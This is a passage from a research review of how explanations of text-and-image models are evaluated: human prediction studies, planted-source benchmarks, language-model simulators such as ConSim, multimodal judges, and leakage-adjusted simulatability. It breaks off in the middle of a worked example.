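All four methods revealed a region of the same size, which makes comparing them fairer. The paper calls the task forward simulation, but the correct answer was the object in the photograph, not the model's output. If the model had mistaken a dog for a wolf, "dog" would still have been the right answer. A method therefore does well if it reveals a recognisable part of the object, whether or not the model relied on that part.

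The experiment also had no group without an explanation. People who saw the whole photograph would presumably have done even better, so a more useful control would be a region of the same size chosen without the model, for example by software that finds the most prominent object. It would also help to choose photographs so that the classifier gets half of them right, as in the image study in *Sparks of Explainability* (2025).

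In Prabhakaran and colleagues' experiment, people identified objects about equally well with MorphoSHAP and Grad-CAM heatmaps, but they strongly preferred MorphoSHAP's, choosing them as the best explanation in 60.1% of trials, compared with 15.2% for Grad-CAM. Accuracy was 2 points higher with Grad-CAM, with a margin of error of about 5 points if the 976 reported trials were evenly divided among the four methods. The number of trials is also uncertain, because 43 people with 20 images each would produce 860. Prabhakaran and colleagues conclude that MorphoSHAP significantly improves people's ability to identify the class compared with the baselines, but their test shows only that accuracy differed somewhere among the four methods.

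### When the explanation is known to be correct

In all of these studies, people may have failed because the attribution was inaccurate. Baer and colleagues controlled for this in an experiment that used neither text nor images. They showed 200 people a wavy line with a heatmap over it and asked which of two classes a simulated AI would assign. The class depended on one short stretch of the line, which contained a peak for class A or a valley for class B. Random peaks and valleys of similar size elsewhere on the line made this stretch hard to identify. The heatmap showed people where to look without revealing the class.

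For one group, the heatmap was centred on the right stretch. For the other three, Baer and colleagues shifted it so that only part of the highlighted area overlapped with that stretch:

| Overlap | Average accuracy (chance is 50%) |
|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% |
| 85% | 62.5% |
| 70% | 54.4% |
| 55% | 52.5% |

Accuracy was significantly lower at 70% and 55% overlap than at full overlap, while the result at 85% was inconclusive. A fairly small error in location therefore made the heatmap nearly useless for most people.

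Even with full overlap, only 23 of 51 people reached 80% accuracy, and many of the others stayed near chance. Participants had one line, one highlighted area and 20 practice trials with feedback. The random peaks and valleys may have made some trials impossible to get right, but that can't explain why some people did so much better than others on the same task. Evidently, many people don't learn to read an accurate attribution in a few minutes, even with only one modality.

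### Comparing one modality with two

It would be convenient to subtract a multimodal accuracy from a text-only or image-only one and call the difference the cost of mixing modalities. With the existing studies, this isn't a fair comparison. Correcting for chance shows how large the problem is. The last column gives how far people got from chance towards a perfect score, so 50% accuracy on a four-option task becomes (50 − 25)/(100 − 25), or 33%:

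| Study and condition | Input | Chance | Accuracy | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vo and colleagues, AIM | Text | 50% | 90.1% | 80% |
| Arora and colleagues, LIME | Text | 50% | 56.4% | 13% |
| Kim and colleagues, Grad-CAM on birds, model right | Image | 25% | 69.2% | 59% |
| Kim and colleagues, BagNet on birds, model wrong | Image | 25% | 30.0% | 7% |
| *MultiViz*, importance scores only | Text and image | About 25% | 55.0% | 40% |
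| *MultiViz*, full version | Text and image | About 25% | 81.7% | 76% |

Both multimodal results fall within the range of the single-modality ones. Depending on which rows are compared, mixing modalities can appear to lower results by 40 points or raise them by 69. The rows also differ in models, tasks, participants and the chance of leakage, and these differences matter far more than any effect of modality that could be seen in the table.

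Explanation gains are somewhat easier to compare, because each study measures them against its own baseline. Where the explanation couldn't reveal the answer, gains in guessing a model's output were small or unclear for text, and Chandrasekaran and colleagues found no significant gain for questions about images. If people gain almost nothing from an attribution over text alone, adding images can hardly reduce that gain, so these results don't show that a second modality does no harm.

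A fair comparison of text and images would need the same model and task for both, with the same fact sometimes in a sentence and sometimes in a picture. It would also need a display that tests have shown people can read when it covers only the text or only the image.

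## Checking attributions against a known source without human readers

When a reader in the bridge trial names the wrong item, either the attribution was wrong or the reader misread it. Researchers can test the first possibility without readers by using software to check whether an attribution method finds the part of the input the model used. To do this, they need cases where they already know which part that was, and this is hard to establish.

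### Planting the source

One approach is to change the training data so that the model depends on a known feature. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021) illustrates this with X-rays to which an experimenter adds a watermark that matches the label. The experimenter also reassigns labels to weaken their link with the medical features, because the model could otherwise reach high accuracy from those features and ignore the watermark. The model may also use the absence of a watermark, so an attribution that highlights a blank edge can be correct.

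It is still worth checking that the model uses what the experimenter planted, because a trained model in *AttributionLab* (2023) reached 100% accuracy while ignoring one of two planted objects.

*Which Modality Decides?* applies the idea to text and images. Its main test pairs a picture of a coloured digit with a text record that contains a second, unrelated number. The researchers trained one classifier to report the digit and another to report the number. The text gives no information about the digit, so the first classifier must have used the image to get 95.4% of the digits right. The second got every number right, which required using the text.

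The researchers then ran seven attribution methods on 100 inputs per classifier. A "hit" means that the method gave the higher score to the modality the classifier used:

| Method | Hits, image classifier | Hits, text classifier | Image's share, image classifier | Image's share, text classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input×Gradient | 94.3% | 12.0% | 83.9% | 77.3% |
| KernelSHAP | 99.7% | 40.0% | 63.1% | 51.6% |
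| MM-SHAP | 28.0% | 97.0% | 45.0% | 35.4% |
| EAGLE | 67.7% | 93.7% | 55.9% | 30.7% |
| MultiViz | 57.3% | 100.0% | 51.7% | 26.5% |
| InterSHAP | 100.0% | 100.0% | 91.2% | 2.0% |
| CMA | 100.0% | 100.0% | 87.7% | 4.8% |

A method that always selected "image" would score 100% on the first classifier and 0% on the second. Input×Gradient, which multiplies each input value by its gradient, comes close to that, so it would look excellent if tested only on the image classifier.

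For every method, the image's share falls when the classifier uses only the text. MM-SHAP's falls from 45.0% to 35.4%, but both values are below half, so picking the larger share usually selects text in either case. Some of these methods may therefore respond to what the model uses without putting text and image on a comparable scale. Someone who knew a method's usual split between text and image could probably do better than by picking the larger share.

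CMA, or counterfactual modality attribution, is the paper's own method. It searches for small, realistic edits to the image and the text that change the classifier's prediction, then runs the classifier on all four combinations of original and edited inputs. If f is the log-odds of the original prediction (the logarithm of its probability divided by the probability of all other answers), the contributions are:

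image = f(original image, edited text) − f(both edited)

text = f(edited image, original text) − f(both edited)

CMA reports the interaction separately instead of dividing it between the modalities, as Shapley values do. It calculates the interaction with the usual formula, treating an edited input as a missing one.

This was an easy test for CMA and InterSHAP, which both had perfect hit rates, because they measure what happens when a whole modality changes. If the classifier doesn't use the text, changing the text does almost nothing, so both methods are bound to score the image higher. The researchers also trained a classifier that needs both inputs, but they report no hit rate for it, so the table doesn't show how the methods perform in that case.

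In a second test, the researchers planted shortcuts in known places, such as a 3 × 3-pixel marker in the corner of a digit picture, a "Site:" line in the text and a hospital marker on chest X-rays. They kept only cases in which the classifier followed the shortcut against the other evidence, which happened 77% to 97% of the time. On the X-rays, the hospital marker raised the image's average share in CMA from 18.8% to 77.7%.

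They measured how well each method found the right spot using intersection over union (IoU), the area two regions share divided by the area at least one of them covers. CMA scored 0.97 for the corner marker and 0.84 for the hospital marker. The best of the other methods, MultiViz, scored 0.56 and 0.15. Coarse heatmaps get a low IoU even when they cover the marker, since a 6 × 6 patch that contains the whole corner marker scores only 9/36, or 0.25. The samples also seem to have been tiny, with at most 15 digit pictures or 10 X-rays per group.

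### Comparing a model's account with its behaviour

An experimenter could also simply ask the model what it used. Javadov and colleagues tested such self-explanations by asking their ten models which answers each input alone would have supported. The same rule sorts these claims and the models' actual behaviour, by checking which single-input answers match the answer from both inputs:

| Answer from A alone | Answer from B alone | Category |
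|---|---|---|
| Same | Different | A |
| Different | Same | B |
| Same | Same | Either |
| Different | Different | Both |

In the bridge trial, A is the text and B is the images. If a model answers 1911 when given both, 1908 when given only the text, and 1911 when given only the images, it falls under B.

The next table compares claims and behaviour on two tasks. The first is guessing a film's genres from its plot summary and poster. The second is calculating the maximum flow through a network, which appears as a matrix in the text and as a drawing in the image.

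| Category | Genres, claimed | Genres, actual | Flow, claimed | Flow, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 48.8% | 25.5% | 6.5% | 28.7% |
| Image | 8.3% | 16.9% | 3.1% | 5.8% |
| Either | 28.6% | 19.6% | 88.3% | 54.6% |
| Both | 14.3% | 38.0% | 2.1% | 10.9% |

The models overstated how often one input would have been enough. "Either" is a reasonable claim for the network, because the matrix and the drawing contain the same information, but the models were much better at reading the matrix, by a median of 31.6 percentage points. So an experimenter who puts the same fact in a sentence and a chart can't assume the model could have used either one.

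The models were also bad at predicting the effect of a missing input. When given only the plot or only the poster, they typically predicted that the other input would change their answer for 9.6% of films, but it changed the answer for 70.1%.

Part of these gaps could come from the prompts, because asking for a self-explanation changes the answer. For films, the answer changed in more than half of cases, although a single added genre counts as a change. When Javadov and colleagues measured behaviour with the same kind of prompt they used to collect the claims, the gap for "both" grew. For the eight open-weight models, the measured figure for "both" rose from 41.9% to 54.1%, compared with 14.8% claimed.

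In some of the cases under "either", the model probably needed neither the plot nor the poster. Given only the film's title, one model reached 93% of its full score on genres.

One result favours the self-explanations. Annotators had marked which of six camera views contained the answer to each of 55 questions about driving scenes, and the researchers split the views into two sets of three. When a model's explanation named a single set, that set included the marked view in 97.3% of cases, compared with 86.9% when the model's behaviour pointed to a single set. But a model can identify where the answer should be without having relied on that view, as Javadov and colleagues also note.

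### Editing the region that experts marked

Planted shortcuts are much simpler than real evidence. Xiong, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models*, started from X-rays on which experts had drawn boxes around medical findings. A box shows where a doctor would look, but the model may have used something else, so they kept a case only if it met three conditions:

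- The model correctly answered "Is there evidence of [finding] in the image?"
- Its answer flipped when image-editing software removed the finding from the box.
- Its answer stayed the same after two similar edits outside the box.

The researchers put 6,170 questions to six open models. When the models answered directly, only 1,880 of the roughly 37,000 question-model pairs, or 5%, met all three conditions. On one dataset, Gemma3-4B answered 85% of the questions correctly, but only 3% of the questions met the conditions. One likely reason is that the questions seem to cover only findings that are present, so a model that tends to answer "yes" will be right without using the box.

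Xiong and colleagues then tested 11 existing attribution methods and their own, MedFocus, by turning each explanation into boxes and comparing these with the experts'. These are the IoU scores for some of the methods, in percent:

| Method | ImaGenome | VinDR-CXR | PadChest-GR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-weighted attention | 39.2 | 7.7 | 22.7 |
| Grad-CAM | 34.5 | 8.5 | 20.3 |
| Occlusion (covering one patch at a time) | 22.2 | 13.6 | 20.6 |
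| Asking the model for coordinates | 8.2 | 2.5 | 7.6 |
| MedFocus | 54.3 | 14.9 | 33.0 |

Gradient-weighted attention scored highest of the existing methods on two of the three datasets, but its boxes included practically 100% of the area the experts marked, so they probably covered almost the whole image. If so, its score of 39.2% mostly reflects how much of an X-ray the experts' boxes fill, and no existing method did better on those two datasets than a box around the whole image.

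The low scores might also come from the fixed threshold for turning heatmaps into boxes. Xiong and colleagues checked this by tuning the threshold for three of the methods. Tuning raised those methods' average scores from between 13% and 20% to about 26%, roughly the average for gradient-weighted attention.

MedFocus covers named body parts, such as the left lung, one at a time, along with a few pairs. It then picks the part or pair whose removal most reduces the probability of the model's answer. It did much better on two datasets, but the comparison favours it somewhat, because the answer key also depends on removing regions and because MedFocus takes its list of body parts from ImaGenome, the dataset where its lead is largest. On VinDR-CXR, it beat occlusion by only about one point.

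The three conditions show that the model needed the marked region, but not that it used only that region. As Xiong and colleagues acknowledge, the model may also rely on cues elsewhere in the image, and a method that correctly highlights such a cue loses points. The benchmark also never varies the text, so it can't test whether a method divides credit correctly between text and image.

### Finding the source in a long document

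*MultAttnAttrib* introduces MultAttrEval, a benchmark that is closer to the bridge trial because a method has to find both the right modality and the right passage or image. It uses 20 documents with 253 images. A model wrote each question and answer from a paragraph, an image, or a related combination. Automatic checks then removed questions that the chosen source didn't support, and text questions whose evidence appeared in too many other paragraphs. For combined questions, the text and the image each had to supply a different part of the answer.

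The method receives the document, the question and the answer, and has to cite the source. The score, F1, combines precision P (the share of citations that are right) and recall R (the share of the right sources that the method cites) as 2PR/(P + R). These are the results on 608 test questions:

| Method | Text | Image | Text and image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-30B, asked for citations | 0.485 | 0.617 | 0.493 |
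| *MultAttnAttrib*, using Qwen's attention | 0.596 | 0.776 | 0.582 |
| GPT-5.4, asked for citations | 0.596 | 0.732 | 0.511 |
| GPT-5.4 with a search step and image captions | 0.888 | 0.759 | 0.663 |

The second method uses attention weights from only some of the model's attention heads, each of which calculates its own set of weights. The researchers replaced the evidence with material from another document and chose the heads whose attention to that spot dropped.

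The study concludes that combined questions are harder. They are harder than image questions, but they are clearly harder than text questions only in the last row. In the first two rows, the text and combined scores are almost the same.

Part of the difference comes from the scoring. The source for a combined question is one passage and an average of 1.78 images. If the source is one passage and two images, a method that cites only the passage has perfect precision but a recall of 1/3, so its F1 is 0.5. GPT-5.4 with search and captions had a similar problem, with a precision of 0.918 and a recall of 0.519. Its citations were mostly right but left out about half of the evidence, so someone relying on them would often name one block when the answer needed two or more.

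A stronger model also helped less on combined questions. With each model's best prompting setup, moving from Qwen to GPT-5.4 raised F1 by 0.33 for text, 0.15 for images and 0.10 for the combination.

But the known source here is where the evidence is, and nobody checked that a model used it. A citation counts as correct even if the model could have answered from its training. The researchers could fix this by adding a test like Xiong and colleagues' and keeping only questions where replacing the source changes the model's answer.

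### When deleting the right region changes little

Without a known source, researchers often use a deletion test. They remove the highest-scoring parts of the image first and record how quickly the model's confidence falls. Ky, Ghamizi and Cordy (2026), in *Measuring Cross-Modal Synergy*, argue that this test doesn't work well for multimodal models. In their example, the question is "Is there a tennis racket?" and the explanation is a hand-drawn box around the racket. Deleting the racket hardly reduced the model's confidence.

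They blame redundancy between the text and the image. Suppose a model is certain of its answer and could get it from either one alone. Its confidence stays at 1 however much of the image is removed, so even a perfect explanation gets the worst possible score on a deletion test. The opposite test starts with a blank image and adds the highest-scoring parts first. Confidence is again 1 throughout, so even a random explanation gets the best possible score.

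The racket result may also have occurred because the model answers "yes" whatever the image shows, since that is usually the right answer to such questions. In that case the model didn't use the racket, and the box's low score is correct. The box marks only where the racket is, which may not be what the model relied on, and a flat deletion curve can't show whether the model used the racket.

Ky and colleagues also ranked nine methods, including random scores, by how well they did on image tests and on text tests. The two rankings were unrelated, with a Kendall's τ of −0.06 (1 means the same order and 0 no relation). They see this as a failure of the tests. It could also mean that some methods score image patches well and words badly. Nine methods are too few to say much about the correlation.

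Their alternative, synergistic faithfulness, removes the highest-scoring patches, the highest-scoring words, and both together. It then calculates:

f(both removed) − f(patches removed) − f(words removed) + f(nothing removed)

Here f is the model's confidence in its answer. The software repeats this calculation for increasingly large shares of the input, does the matching calculation while adding parts to a blank input, and averages the results. On 200 inputs, the averages agreed closely with directly calculated Shapley interactions (a rank correlation of 0.92) and took 11 seconds per input to compute instead of 281.

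The formula works well when the model needs both a patch and a word. An explanation that marks both gets 0 − 0 − 0 + 1 = +1, while one that marks irrelevant parts gets 1 − 1 − 1 + 1 = 0. But if either the patch or the word is enough on its own, the correct explanation gets 0 − 1 − 1 + 1 = −1, which is worse than the irrelevant one. If the model uses only the patch, the correct explanation gets 0 − 0 − 1 + 1 = 0, the same as the irrelevant one.

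So the new measure doesn't solve the redundancy problem that motivated it. It makes sense for inputs where the model needs text and image together, and Ky and colleagues chose datasets meant to make guessing from the text difficult. On these datasets, random scores averaged 0.073 and the best method, AttnLRP, averaged 0.102. Two methods designed specifically for vision-language models reached only 0.081. Ky and colleagues suggest this may be because they mostly highlight recognisable objects.

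Measures of interaction are rare, and *Decoding the Multimodal Maze* found no study that used one designed for multimodal models. But reporting the formula's four outputs separately would be more informative, because together they can distinguish sole, redundant and joint use of the modalities.

### Whether anyone can read the result

In all of these tests, software interprets the attribution scores. It adds up the scores for each modality, turns the top tenth of a heatmap into boxes, or applies a threshold it tuned on 90 practice questions. A person sees the same scores as patches of colour and has to judge them by eye. A method can therefore pass every test here while readers still name the wrong block.

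For images, automatic scores have poorly predicted how well people perform with attributions. Nguyen and colleagues compared people's accuracy at checking labels with three measures of how well a heatmap matched the object's location, and the highest correlation was 0.22. Colin and colleagues found that deletion scores and two similar measures were poor predictors of how much an attribution helped people predict a model's decisions.

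They also found that the regions highlighted for the two classes looked more alike on ImageNet, where attributions didn't help, than on the two datasets where they did. This similarity could explain the result even if the attributions were accurate. If a model tells two kinds of animal apart by their fur, and the fur looks the same to a person, a perfectly accurate heatmap won't help that person predict the model's answer.

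Neither study included text, so it is unclear how far this applies to mixed inputs. An experimenter could test this by showing readers only the trials in which the attribution matched the known source.

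## Language models as stand-ins for human readers

Human studies are slow and usually small. Some researchers therefore replace the human reader with a language model, called a simulator, which receives the explanations and predicts the explained model's output. *ConSim* (Poché, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) ran 24,560 combinations of datasets, models and explanations this way for about $7. But a simulator can score well without using the explanations, and there is little evidence that the explanations that help it most also help people most.

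### How ConSim works

ConSim tests explanations made of concepts, not attributions. A concept is a pattern in a text classifier's internal numbers, and the software describes it with the words that activate it most. For a classifier that predicts people's jobs from short biographies, one concept might be "teeth, dentistry", with a positive weight for "dentist".

The test has three phases:

1. The simulator reads a description of the task and, in some versions, a list of the concepts that matter for each class.
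2. It gets 20 texts with the classifier's predictions and, in some versions, the concepts behind each prediction.
3. It predicts the classifier's output on 20 new texts, without explanations, to avoid leaking the output.

Half of the texts in ConSim are ones the classifier got wrong, so a simulator that always gives the true label should score 0.5. ConSim compares two explanation methods only under identical conditions and ranks each method by how many others it usually beats. The same method came first with all three simulators, GPT-4o-mini and two versions of Gemini 1.5.

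When the simulator was given the real class names, explanations made no measurable difference. The researchers suspected that GPT-4o-mini was classifying the texts itself, without using the concepts. When they replaced names such as "surgeon" with labels such as "Class_0", explanations clearly helped.

### High scores without explanations

In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) repeated the procedure with new classifiers and broadly reproduced the ranking. They also added attributions and written justifications, and tried four open models as simulators.

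In one condition, the simulators got only the task description and the class names, with no explanations or examples of the classifier's predictions, but still scored above 0.7 on several datasets. Suppose the classifier got 50 of 100 texts right. If a simulator matches it on 70 texts, at most 50 of those matches can be texts the classifier got right. At least 20 must be mistakes that both models made, which is at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes.

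The simulators had no information about the classifier, so they can't have predicted these mistakes from how it works. Some texts, such as a biography of a surgeon who mostly teaches, probably mislead both models. Wrong labels in the dataset would have the same effect. Either way, a score of 0.7 is no evidence that an explanation helped.

The gains over the matching baselines were small. With three of the four simulators, concepts generally added one to three points. Attributions helped significantly with only one simulator, and written justifications did not help significantly with any. The fourth simulator, Llama-3.1-8B, did worse on average with every type of explanation.

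The test also couldn't separate good attribution methods from bad ones. LIME ranked first of the ten, but its average lead over each of the others was only 0.001 to 0.004, and none of the 45 differences between pairs of methods was significant.

Small gains could mean that the explanations contained little useful information. But several results suggest that the simulators were mostly solving the task themselves:

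- Their predictions with and without explanations were largely the same. Any two versions of the prompt led to the same prediction 77% to 90% of the time.
- On film reviews, they nearly always gave the true sentiment, so they matched the classifier only about half the time.
- On one set of biographies, a method that described "dentist" with words such as "teeth" scored 0.712 on average. So did a method whose main concept for "dentist" was about professors and scholarship.
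- Telling a simulator to reproduce the classifier's output even when it disagreed generally lowered its score.

Explanations helped most with emotions that are hard to tell apart, such as anger and annoyance, so the simulators probably used the explanations to some extent. These simulators had at most 15 billion parameters and didn't reason before answering. A stronger simulator might make better use of explanations but might also need them less.

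### An explanation that only names the class

Hiding the class names stops a simulator from solving the task directly but creates another shortcut. Poché and colleagues demonstrated this with a deliberately useless explanation, in which each concept is just the name of a class. If the classifier outputs "surgeon", the explanation gives "surgeon" as the reason.

This explanation scored within 0.002 of no explanation when the simulator already knew the class names. With the names hidden, it scored 0.022 higher than the best real method and 0.138 higher than no explanation, because it revealed that Class_0 meant "surgeon", which let the simulator classify the texts itself.

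So when the class names are hidden, even a gain over the baseline can be misleading. Part of the real methods' gains may come from the same shortcut, since "teeth" and "dentistry" identify a class almost as well as "dentist" does, so removing the class names from the explanations wouldn't fully solve the problem. Poché and colleagues recommend including the class-naming explanation as a control whenever the names are hidden. In the bridge trial, a similar control would give the simulator the answer 1911 without any shading. Leakage-adjusted simulatability is another attempt to deal with such leaks.

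### Sentences and single words

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* compared attributions with the models' own written explanations. A model answered a question about a Wikipedia passage, and a perturbation method found the sentence and the word that influenced the answer most. A template turned these into statements such as "The model mainly relies on the following sentences". The simulator, GPT-5-mini, then predicted the model's answer to another question about the same passage.

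The table gives the gain in exactly correct predictions, in percentage points, over 1,204 pairs of questions:

| Explanation | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top sentence | +16.9 | +9.9 | +14.7 |
| Top sentence and top word | +8.9 | +8.1 | +8.8 |
| Top word | −0.3 | −1.1 | +0.6 |
| Attribution reworded by GPT-4o-mini | +1.7 | +2.2 | +2.4 |
| Model's justification, written after its answer | +3.2 | +2.8 | +4.5 |
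| Model's reasoning, written before its answer | +24.0 | +18.4 | +22.3 |

Sentences helped much more than single words. The choice of sentence also mattered, because a random sentence added only 4.5 points for Llama.

However, the sentence may have helped partly by supplying facts. The paper's formal description lists the passage among the simulator's inputs, but the published prompts don't show it. In one example without an explanation, the simulator guessed that the "Office of Eastern Medicine" was founded in 1890. According to the model's reasoning, the passage mentioned only an Office of Western Medicine, founded in 1263. That guess would be strange if the simulator had the passage. Without the passage, a whole sentence would give the simulator far more information than a single word such as "Arthur".

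The results for written reasoning also suggest that much of the benefit came from information about the subject. When the simulator used Llama's reasoning to predict the other two models' answers, the gain was still 18.2 points on average, about three quarters of the gain when predicting Llama's own answers.

The size of the gain also depends on the simulator. When DeepSeek-R1 replaced GPT-5-mini, the top sentence added only 3.9 points for Llama, as did the sentence and word together. Single words again didn't help. The two simulators made the same prediction only 28.6% of the time when given the top sentence.

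Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein (2024), in *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework*, partly avoided the problem of extra facts. They trained a second model to imitate the first, gave it the full input along with the attributions, and kept the number of distinct words the same for each type of attribution. Pairs of phrases helped more than single words, but this may be because the pairs also showed which parts of the input interacted, rather than because the units were longer.

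This modestly supports scoring whole sentences instead of single words in a block experiment, and perhaps image regions instead of patches. The advantage may be smaller for readers in the bridge trial, because they can already see all four items and would learn nothing new about the bridge from a quoted sentence. Neither study used images, so the case for regions rests only on analogy.

### Judges that can see the image

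For inputs with images, the closest study asked models to judge answers rather than predict them. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, used 180 questions about medical images, charts and pictures that tend to make models report things that aren't there. Each question came with an answer; 96 of the answers were wrong and 84 were correct. Fourteen multimodal models received each image and rated the answer on a four-point scale from definitely incorrect to definitely correct.

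The image, question and answer stayed the same, and only the explanation changed. The judges got either no explanation or one of these:

- a plain justification of the answer
- the step-by-step reasoning that came with the answer
- a deliberately persuasive argument
- empty phrases that would fit any answer
- the reasoning for a different question

Plausible explanations made the judges more willing to accept any answer:

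| Explanation | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 23.3% |
| Plain justification | 29.7% | 12.6% |
| Reasoning | 28.6% | 11.7% |
| Persuasive argument | 29.9% | 12.6% |

The judges accepted 57.6% of wrong answers without an explanation and about 70% with one. But their overall accuracy fell only from 58.3% to about 56.5%, because they also accepted more of the correct answers. Accuracy alone would therefore hide most of the effect.

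Cai and colleagues separate the ability to tell right from wrong answers (d′) from the general tendency to reject (c). If W is the share of wrong answers that a judge rejects and C is the share of correct answers that it rejects, then:

d′ = z(W) − z(C)

c = ½[z(W) + z(C)]

Here z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes zero and smaller shares become negative. For the averages without an explanation, z(W) is −0.19 and z(C) is −0.73, so d′ is 0.54 and c is −0.46. With a plain justification, d′ is 0.61 and c is −0.84. The judges' ability to tell the answers apart (d′) hardly changed, while their tendency to reject (c) fell by 0.38. Cai and colleagues calculated these values for each judge before averaging and found a similar drop in c, 0.39, with no clear change in d′.

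The effect of an explanation depended on its content. Empty phrases made the judges slightly stricter, and reasoning for a different question made them much stricter. Persuasive language had no more effect than a plain justification. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna were exceptions among the judges because they rejected more wrong answers when they had an explanation.

Knowing the answer didn't fully protect the judges from persuasive arguments either. On 70 easy questions, they answered correctly 93.2% of the time when asked directly, but persuasive arguments reduced the share of wrong answers they rejected from 84% to 77%.

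Marking the image made the judges even less likely to reject wrong answers. In a separate test with photographs, 12 of the judges rejected 73.0% of wrong answers without an explanation and 57.5% with a plain justification. This fell to 50.3% when a red box also surrounded the object named in the answer. The box looked like an attribution, although it wasn't one.

Judging an answer is a different task from simulating a model. Suppose a model misreads the year on the plaque as 1917 and its explanation defends that year. A judge that follows the explanation will wrongly accept 1917, while a simulator that follows it will correctly predict the model's answer. The judges' error rates therefore can't be used to estimate how often simulators fail.

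When a model stands in for a human reader, a written explanation can probably also outweigh an image that the model can see. If the explanation misrepresents what the model being explained used, the simulator may follow it anyway. An experimenter can check this by scoring trials with accurate and inaccurate explanations separately, and by including empty and mismatched explanations as controls.

### Whether simulators read explanations as people do

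The best evidence of agreement with people comes from Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*. They asked people and language models what an explanation implied about a model's answer to a related question. The table shows their agreement as Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect:

| Task | Between people | GPT-4 and people | GPT-3 and people |
|---|---|---|---|
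| Yes/no questions about facts | 0.504 | 0.486 | 0.339 |
| Choosing the better of two replies | 0.265 | 0.296 | 0.058 |

GPT-4 agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other, but that agreement wasn't very high, especially on the second task. The explanations were written sentences, and the instructions were to work out what followed from them logically, which is quite different from interpreting a heatmap.

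Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, gave people and two language models the same task of predicting a model's answers to altered questions. Explanations helped both the people and the language models. The weaker language model gained about 30 points and the stronger one about 15, partly because the stronger one already predicted better without explanations. Because these gains differ so much, neither reliably predicts how much people would gain.

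Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs*, repeated a human study with seven language models as participants. The original study compared two kinds of explanation for an app's verdicts, such as whether someone was over the drink-driving limit. The best models reproduced six of the study's nine statistical conclusions, including all those about predicting the app's verdict, but did worst on those about people's confidence.

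Matching six of the nine conclusions is fairly weak evidence, because a model could do it by chance. If each conclusion had an even chance of matching, a model would match at least six about a quarter of the time, and the researchers tried seven models. They also warn that the original study may have been in the models' training data.

*ConSim* cites this work as evidence that simulators resemble people, but acknowledges that there is "no actual proof" that people would produce the same ranking of explanations. Three of the simulators in the 2026 replication made the same predictions about 85% of the time, but this agreement doesn't settle the question because they may have been taking the same shortcut.

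None of this evidence covers attributions over text and images together. The nearest multimodal comparison is *Multimodal Large Language Models as Synthetic Participants in Video-Based Studies* (2026), in which 673 people reported their sensory responses to short videos and two models predicted those responses. The models' predictions matched people's responses much less closely than people's responses matched each other. However, people's sensory responses to a video have little to do with how they read a heatmap.

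The format of the attribution is another reason to doubt that a language model can stand in for a human reader. A model that gets the scores as numbers can add them up exactly, so its accuracy would not reflect any trouble people have adding them up by eye. Giving the model a screenshot of the display would be a fairer test, although it may not process faint colours as people do.

To test whether language models can stand in for human readers, an experimenter could give both the same block trials and compare their mistakes as well as their accuracy.

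Simulators may already be useful for screening trials before people see them. If a simulator can name the right block without the attribution, many people probably can too, so the trial would be a poor test of whether they can read the attribution.

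## What prediction accuracy says about the quality of an explanation

A useful explanation has to reflect what drove the model's decision, and people have to be able to understand it. Prediction accuracy combines both in one number, but it also rises when people work out the decision in some other way. So accuracy alone doesn't prove that an explanation is good or bad.

### Faithful or not, readable or not

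In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) define faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning, and plausibility as how convincing it is to people. They argue that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when explanations have legal consequences.

An explanation can be readable without being plausible. In the bridge trial, a heatmap could clearly mark the paragraph about the ferry, but readers might find it hard to believe that the model took the bridge's opening year from there.

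An explanation can be faithful without being readable, and the other way round:

| | People can read it | People can't read it |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | A heatmap over the snow, for a model that tells huskies from wolves by the background | A list of all the model's parameters |
| Unfaithful | A heatmap that traces the outlines in a photograph, whatever the model does | Random scores scattered over words and patches |

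The two faithful examples come from Colin and colleagues. The outlines are based on a finding in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) that some methods produce heatmaps that don't depend on the model. The paper compares these methods to edge detection, which needs no model.

Suppose readers see only the explanation. They would score near chance with either a list of parameters or a set of random scores. The traced outlines would lead them to the right answer if the model happened to use the outlined object, and to the wrong one if it used the background. High accuracy is therefore consistent with both readable explanations, the outlines and the heatmap over the snow, while low accuracy is consistent with every explanation except the heatmap.

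It is also hard to know whether a real explanation is faithful. Nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, so researchers use indirect measures. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes validating faithfulness as an open problem. Tests with a planted source avoid this problem, but mostly in simple cases.

### High accuracy without understanding

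People can predict many of a good model's outputs just by knowing the subject. If a model and a reader each answer 90% of questions correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated, they give the same answer at least 81% of the time. Subtracting the prediction accuracy people reach without explanations removes this effect.

The baseline doesn't remove leakage, where an explanation reveals the model's output without showing how the model reached it. *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development* (Im, Andreas and Zhou, 2023) gives the example of a bird detector whose heatmap highlights the upper half of the picture if the model detects a bird and the lower half if it doesn't. Anyone who notices the pattern can predict every output without learning which features the model uses.

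Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, propose a score that limits the effect of leakage. An observer, in their case a language model called T5, predicts each output from the input alone, from the explanation alone, and from both. An item counts as leaking if the explanation alone was enough. The score is the average of the explanation gains in the two groups:

LAS = ½ × (gain on leaking items + gain on non-leaking items)

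In this invented example, 80 of 100 items leak:

| Items | Number | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking | 80 | 60% | 100% | +40 points |
| Non-leaking | 20 | 60% | 50% | −10 points |
| All | 100 | 60% | 90% | +30 points |

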